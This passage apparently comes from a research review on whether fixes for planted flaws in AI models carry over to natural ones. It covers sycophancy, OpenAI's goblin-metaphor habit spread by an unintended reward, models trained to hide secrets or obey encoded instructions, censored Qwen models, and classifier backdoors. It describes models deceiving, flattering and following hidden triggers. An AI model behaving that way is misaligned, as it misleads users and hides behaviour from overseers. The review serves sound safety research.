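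Praise and agreement are easier to separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise as flattering the user whether or not the claim is true. It uses interventions on models to argue that these are distinct behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work. A model can do this without changing its position on anything, so a repair that stops it from adopting wrong answers could leave the flattery unchanged.

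A repair can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. After Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma to stay calm, it resisted suggested answers in 71% of cases, up from 65%, but sided with users' stated opinions in 94%, up from 91%. Ordinary instruction training had the same two effects, raising the rates to 74% and 95%. Part of the gain in resistance came from the model learning to give answers in a readable format. In contrast to the increase in agreement, ordinary fine-tuning had almost entirely removed planted flattery in another experiment, although the two experiments measured different forms of sycophancy in different models.

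A single planted form of sycophancy does not represent the natural flaw well, and trials on natural sycophancy have the same problem when they use only one test.

### How OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o

To quickly stop the trouble its sycophantic GPT-4o update was causing, OpenAI withdrew the whole update and returned to an earlier version. Rolling back is a reliable repair if a good earlier version exists, but it discards the update's improvements and keeps any sycophancy the earlier version had.

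Withdrawing the update could not reveal the cause either, because it removed all of the update's changes at once. To test whether users' ratings were to blame, as it suspected, the company would have had to repeat the training without them and keep everything else unchanged, as Xiao and Aranguri did with the preference data for OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues found that preference training usually adds little sycophancy in three open models, but that does not rule out the ratings as the cause in GPT-4o, which became noticeably more sycophantic after one particular update.

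### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in much more detail how a natural flaw can spread. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not very concerned until the habit became much more obvious in GPT-5.4.

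The first clue was where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, one of which was called "Nerdy" and had instructions to be playful. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The playful instructions could explain some of this, but not the increase from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore took responses the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, which nobody had intended.

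Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. To explain this, OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature metaphors more common, some of the model's responses became SFT data, and training on those responses strengthened the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

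*Countdown-Code* had shown a related process, in which a few bad SFT examples grew into a habit during reinforcement learning. In the goblin case, the flaw also passed from reinforcement learning into SFT data, and so from one model to the next. The goblin case also shows how a natural flaw can begin with something like a trigger and later appear without it. A planted backdoor that stays tied to its trigger does not reproduce this change.

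OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures then fell in GPT-5.4, which the company attributes to retiring the personality. That step only stopped users from selecting the instructions that brought out the habit most. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI instructed the model to avoid mentioning them in its coding tool, Codex.

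The habit's persistence in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that it had become part of the model and did not depend on the personality's instructions. The evidence about the repair is much weaker. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, and it reports no model trained with only one of the changes and no measurements from a model trained with both. Filtering failed to remove bold text in OLMo 3, which is a reason to doubt that deleting the word "goblin" would be enough. But assistants don't normally mention goblins, so specific examples may matter more for that habit than for bold text.

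### Flaws that nobody notices

All of these flaws were easy to notice. Xiao and Aranguri found theirs because a collection of user conversations contained many harmful requests in the same unusual format. Reports of Google's models expressing despair over failed tasks had circulated publicly before Soligo and colleagues measured the problem, and OpenAI could count mentions of goblins by searching for the word. People might never notice a model giving slightly worse financial advice to users with little education, because each answer would look reasonable on its own.

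This probably makes natural flaws look easier to repair than they are, because the features that make a flaw noticeable also help with repairing it. If a judge model can recognise distress in a single reply, researchers can use the judge to build preference pairs and check the repair. They can't do this for a flaw that shows up only in a comparison of thousands of answers. Researchers can plant such a flaw, as with the models that recommend different treatments depending on a patient's race or age, so planted flaws cover some cases that trials on known natural flaws leave out.

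Developers could also search for changes without choosing a behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri compared random training examples with random user prompts, using the same kind of difference vectors, and grouped the ones that matched. One group showed that DPO had made OLMo 2 more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers do not claim that this search alone would have found the role of formatting instructions. In another group of harmful requests, the accepted responses were refusals, yet the model had still learned to comply, so someone reading the data would have expected the opposite.

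Ai2 (2026) describes a later version of this work on OLMo 3, in which Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour from the preference data before a full training run. Goodfire again traced harmful compliance to examples that rewarded it. It also found a change that no safety test would have covered: preference training made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The method still requires the preference data, and someone has to decide which of the changes it finds are flaws.

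## Studies that try the same methods on planted and natural flaws

The most direct way to test whether repair methods transfer between planted and natural flaws is to try the same methods on both. Ideally, both flaws would involve the same behaviour at the same strength, in two copies of the same model. If a method worked on only one copy, the likely reason would be how the flaw arose.

Few studies try the same methods on both planted and natural flaws. Researchers have to know a natural flaw well enough to score a diagnosis or repair, and they need a similar model without the flaw in which to plant a copy. OLMo 2 meets both conditions, since researchers could plant its formatting flaw in the checkpoint from before preference training and try the same repairs there. But most of the evidence comes from studies that use similar methods on flaws that differ in more than whether they were planted.

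### Comparing rankings

Spearman's rank correlation gives a way to score how closely the order of methods on planted flaws matches their order on natural ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods, and d is the difference between a method's rank on planted flaws and its rank on natural ones. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means the planted ranking does not help predict the natural one.

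Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on planted flaws and 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 on natural ones. The differences are −1, 1, −2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Five methods can come in 120 different orders, and 21 of those give a correlation of at least 0.6, so chance alone would produce one this high 17.5% of the time. With ten methods, it would do so less than 5% of the time.

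### Planted secrets and censored facts

Two studies of hidden knowledge provide the closest match between planted and natural flaws in language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without revealing their content. A third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

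The team planted all the secrets by SFT with LoRA adapters and mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data. In an earlier draft, the models with a secret word or gender were trained without the chat data, and tools that read activations did unrealistically well on the secret word. Minder and colleagues found this effect in narrow fine-tuning. To test a technique, the researchers gave its output to a small language model, which guessed the secret.

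In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried many of the same techniques on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. The team chose 90 test questions from 960 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had generated, and collected over 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They took ten answers to each question from the model being tested and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

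The table shows both sets of results, and those for the planted secrets come from the test in which the researchers asked for the secret directly. The figures for the secret word and the user's gender are shares of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The figure for the encoded instruction is a rating from 0 to 100 of how close the best of five guesses came. The Qwen figures are shares of facts recovered.

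| Technique | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13 | 50% | 69% | 26% |
| Prefilled reply | 4% | 96 | 95% | 77% | 37% |
| Prefilled user turn | 7% | 97 | 98% | 54% | 18% |
| Examples in the prompt | 2% | 18 | 56% | 86% | 50% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best version | 3% | 42 | 87% | No score | No score |
| Steering | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 85% | 40% |
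| Honesty fine-tuning | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 77% | 73% |

Prefilling, in which the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is", worked extremely well on two of the planted secrets. It barely worked on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word, and success improved when the researchers asked for it in another language. Because the success rate varied by more than 90 points among planted secrets, the result on any one of them could not have been used to predict how well prefilling would work on the two Qwen models, both of which it helped moderately. Prefilling is less effective on the smaller Qwen model because that model writes out its reasoning even when researchers try to prevent it.

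Prefilling the user turn makes the model complete a message from the user instead of its own reply. Training to keep a secret mostly shapes the assistant's replies, so the model may reveal more when it writes the user's part. Prefilling the user turn was the best technique on all three planted secrets, yet both Qwen models did worse with it than with no technique. The smaller one usually stopped after a few words. The larger one tended to finish the user's message and then write another censored answer. A similar technique had also failed on the Llama copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model, whose flaw was planted, so the Qwen results don't show that the technique fails on natural flaws in general.

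Putting examples in the prompt had the opposite pattern. For the planted secrets, dialogues in which an assistant revealed something the user had asked it to keep quiet made little difference, perhaps because the models could not take in enough of them at once. For Qwen, adding 16 general questions with the model's own truthful answers was among the most effective techniques. Unrelated chat examples also made Qwen more honest, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having earlier conversation in the context.

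These are the only three techniques with scores in both studies. On all the planted secrets, the prefilled user turn ranked first, the prefilled reply second and examples last. The order was reversed on both Qwen models, so the rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. A developer who trusted the planted ranking would have chosen the worst of the three techniques for Qwen. However, this is weak evidence about planted and natural flaws in general, because a complete reversal of three methods happens by chance one time in six and the two studies used different examples.

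Sparse autoencoders helped with two of the planted secrets but gave no clear benefit on Qwen. Casademunt and colleagues found that most features only reflected the words in the text, and they left the method out of their main comparison. Their test was stricter because they excluded keywords about Chinese topics when they generated the feature descriptions. Otherwise the autoencoder might have worked only as a search tool for text about China. The tasks also differed, since the user's gender is a broad concept that one feature can easily represent, while the censored facts include details such as the use of candles to commemorate the Tiananmen protests.

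Cywiński and colleagues did not test steering or honesty fine-tuning, so results for these methods on planted flaws have to come from other studies. Adding an honesty direction made the auditing agent less successful on AuditBench, but steering towards truthfulness helped both Qwen models. Differences in scoring may explain this. Every additional true statement counts in the Qwen test, whereas the AuditBench agent also had to work out which of the model's statements pointed to its hidden behaviour.

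Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts Qwen3-VL-8B recovered from 26% to 73%, far more than any other method. The training examples had nothing to do with censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. The gain in Qwen3-32B was only 8 points, smaller than the gains from steering or examples. So the best method differed even between two censored models from the same family.

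Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, since training on an ordinary chat dataset also made the models more truthful, though less so than honesty training. When the researchers replaced that dataset's answers with ones written by a DeepSeek model, honesty fell. An untargeted baseline can therefore help or harm depending on the source of its answers.

In a model with a planted habit of secretly obeying encoded instructions, honesty training mostly destroyed the behaviour and produced false confessions. It may similarly have weakened Qwen's habit of censoring, which earlier training had installed. But a censored model that stops censoring states the facts, which the researchers count as success, while a model that stops following hidden instructions has nothing left to confess.

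### Two techniques that seem to carry over

Casademunt and colleagues also gave Qwen plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The text contained a "Chinese AI" evading a question, followed by criticism of its answer, and ended just as an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply. This raised the share of facts recovered from 69% to 85% in the larger model and from 26% to 61% in the smaller one. Text continuation had also been the best tool on AuditBench, where it worked mainly on models that had learned their flaw from documents. The AuditBench tool did not require a correct guess about the flaw, but the text for Qwen practically described it.

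The other technique detects falsehoods instead of eliciting facts. The researchers showed each Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Averaged over true and false answers, Qwen3-32B was right 86% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers note that earlier studies, including one on models trained to be dishonest, also found this simple method effective. It only requires the model to still recognise the truth, which may be possible after both planted lying and censorship.

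Text continuation and examples in the prompt, the two best techniques that need no access to a model's weights, also worked on much larger censored models. Without them, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B revealed 26% to 41% of the facts. With text continuation they revealed 80% to 92%, and with examples in the prompt, 67% to 92%. This is good evidence that the techniques transfer from one censored model to another, which is different from transfer between planted and natural flaws.

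### What else differs between the two studies

The planted secrets were in Gemma and Llama models, not Qwen. Each planted model had a single secret and almost never revealed it, while Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the censored facts over ten answers without any special technique, so techniques had much less room to improve results on Qwen.

The choice of questions also affects how the methods rank. Casademunt and colleagues selected questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely rather than ones it always refused. They expect that removing the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues discovered, would work best on questions the models always refuse. On their own questions, removing it raised the larger model to 86%, about the same as putting examples in the prompt, but raised the smaller one only to 42%.

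Because the developers wanted the censorship, they may also have trained it in with demonstrations much like those researchers use to plant flaws. If so, the contrast between the two studies reflects differences in task and model more than the difference between planted and natural flaws, and it is weak evidence about sycophancy that nobody intended.

A cleaner experiment would plant censorship of the same 90 questions in an uncensored model and match its rate of false answers to that of the naturally censored model. One candidate is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues considered it for their tests but found that it gave far fewer false answers than R1.

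### Backdoors in normally trained classifiers

Research on image classifiers provides an older comparison in which planted and natural flaws have almost the same form. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern such as a small coloured patch to some training images and labels them all as, say, "bird". The trained model then classifies anything with the patch as a bird. For many of these triggers, the change to an image x is

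x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where m is 1 for pixels that the trigger replaces and 0 elsewhere, t holds the new pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If an image has three pixels with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the trigger sets the last one to 1, the result is (0.2, 0.9, 1).

A natural backdoor is a pattern that has the same effect as a planted trigger, but on a model whose training data nobody tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched for such patterns by adjusting a trigger until it pushed most images into a chosen class, while keeping the change small. In one classifier downloaded from the official PyTorch website, a patch covering 0.9% of the image changed the classification of 94% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Language classifiers have natural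 backdoors too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed one model's classification of 90% of them.

The team first checked their detectors on planted backdoors, then used them on 56 normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors. The best of three existing scanners found 65, partly because those scanners detected only patches, while the new detectors also looked for changes such as colour filters or faint patterns across the whole image. It is debatable whether some of the 315 are flaws. One type of trigger replaces half the image with half of another picture, and a classifier that changes its answer in that case is not obviously wrong.

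Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Most triggers built to work on three models also changed over 70% of answers in models with other designs trained on the same images, probably because the models rely on the same superficial features. A planted trigger, by contrast, introduces a feature that has no use outside the attack.

Fine-pruning, a repair designed for planted backdoors, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images and then briefly retrains the model. This approach makes sense if the backdoor uses neurons that are otherwise idle. It had almost no effect on natural patch triggers, presumably because these activate the same neurons as ordinary recognition. Tao and colleagues report similar results for two other repairs.

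Model hardening, which searches for triggers during retraining and teaches the model to ignore them, worked better. Earlier work had shown that it can remove both planted and natural patches. In one model, hardening against patches cut their success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 percentage points. It cut the success rate of triggers that change an image's style only from 90% to 73%. Hardening against style triggers reduced that rate to 36% but left patches at 82%. A repair that works on both planted and natural patches can therefore still fail on another kind of natural trigger.

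The way researchers test these repairs makes natural backdoors look harder to remove. After repairing a planted backdoor, researchers normally test the model with the original trigger. Tao and colleagues instead searched for new natural triggers in models repaired by fine-pruning, so the repair had to work against the best trigger they could find afterwards. The same search would probably succeed on a model whose planted backdoor had been completely removed, because the model would still have natural ones.

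### A defence tested on both kinds

In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tested a single defence on planted and natural backdoors. In the three-pixel example, every image with the trigger has a last value of 1, so they all lie on one plane in the space of possible images. The researchers argue that a model with a backdoor assigns this whole plane to the target class. It can do so when certain neurons are active on nearly every input and therefore behave almost linearly.

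The NONE defence pauses training to look for these neurons. It discards training images that activate them unusually strongly, resets the neurons to new starting values, and resumes training.

According to the paper's summary, NONE reduced the success rate of standard planted attacks by a factor of 54.83 and that of natural ones by a factor of only 1.75. Averaged over all the planted attacks in the main comparison, success fell from 93.3% to 1.9%, a factor of about 49. On natural backdoors it fell from about 71% to 41%. Ratios exaggerate the difference because, when the final rate is near zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If 3.8% of planted attacks had succeeded instead of 1.9%, the factor would have halved, with almost no practical difference. As a share of the original success rate, NONE removed 98% of the planted flaw and 43% of the natural one, which is still a large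 gap that the lower starting rate for natural backdoors does not explain.

The size of the triggers does not explain the difference either. NONE failed on a planted patch that covered 39% of a small image, but the natural triggers covered only 2% to 12%, and with a planted patch that covered 8%, only about 5% of attacks succeeded. A more likely reason is that NONE works partly by discarding poisoned training images, which a clean dataset does not contain. In two planted attacks, it identified these images with over 98% accuracy.

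The researchers also tried rival defences on both kinds of backdoor:

| Defence | Success of planted attacks | Success of natural attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 80% |
| NONE | 2% | 33% |
| DP-SGD | 30% | 75% |
| Neural attention distillation | 34% | 80% |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 77% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 69% | 79% |

The planted figures are averages over several datasets and attacks. The natural ones come from two networks trained on one dataset, which is why NONE does slightly better here than in the four-network average of 41%. The five defences rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on planted backdoors and 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4 on natural ones, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Random rankings would agree at least this closely about 12% of the time.

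The correlation makes transfer look better than it was. The four defences other than NONE all left the success rate of natural attacks within 5 points of the rate with no defence, so the order among them means little. DP-SGD, which limits the influence of individual training examples and adds noise, came second but reduced the two networks' ordinary accuracy from about 91% to 39% and 53%. A developer who could not use NONE might have chosen DP-SGD because it prevented two thirds of planted attacks, but would have gained almost no protection against natural ones.

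Some of the rival methods fail because they depend on side effects of planting a flaw. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of poisoned examples, and anti-backdoor learning relies on the model learning the planted trigger unusually quickly. Some diagnostic tools for language models similarly depend on the trace left by narrow fine-tuning.

### Planted bugs as a test of interpretability tools

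A tool that finds a planted backdoor may still miss a flaw nobody knew about. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) noted that interpretability tools had rarely identified previously unknown bugs. They argued that one reason is that many tools only analyse how a model handles a given dataset, so they can't reveal problems that the dataset doesn't trigger.

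Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier to measure how much different tools help people find the triggers. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. Even when the image contained a planted patch, most of these tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. A tool that does this poorly on a known flaw, with the trigger visible in the image, is unlikely to do better on an unknown one. Success on planted flaws would be harder to interpret, and Casper and colleagues warn that their benchmark is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value.

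Four of their backdoors come closer to natural flaws. The team changed the labels of some photographs that already contained a particular object, without altering the images, so that the model learned, for instance, to call pictures with a fork "cicada". Ordinary training creates similar associations, such as the one between forks and food. These backdoors worked on only 31% to 43% of test images, compared with 82% to 100% for patches and styles. A tool that missed one of them might therefore have done so because the flaw was more realistic or because it was weaker.

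### Seeded bugs in software

Software engineers have faced the same question for longer. They measure how good a set of tests is by making many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small artificial error. A mutant might replace "less than" with "less than or equal to". This method assumes that tests that catch more mutants also catch more real bugs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared planted faults, called mutants, with 357 real faults in five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. Tests that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real fault. Tests that run more code tend to catch more errors of every kind, but the result held even after the researchers accounted for how much of the program the tests ran.

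For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. The remaining 27% had no matching mutants, so a set of tests could catch every mutant and still miss those faults. An average correlation can therefore support using planted flaws to compare methods even when some natural flaws have no planted counterpart.

The seeding method also affects how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, whereas hand-seeded errors seemed harder to detect than real ones. Flaws planted in AI models may also be unrealistically hard to find when researchers train the model never to disclose them.

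Software researchers could make this comparison because programming projects keep records of real bugs and their fixes. A similar collection for AI would need many documented natural flaws and versions of each model from before the flaw appeared and after it was repaired.
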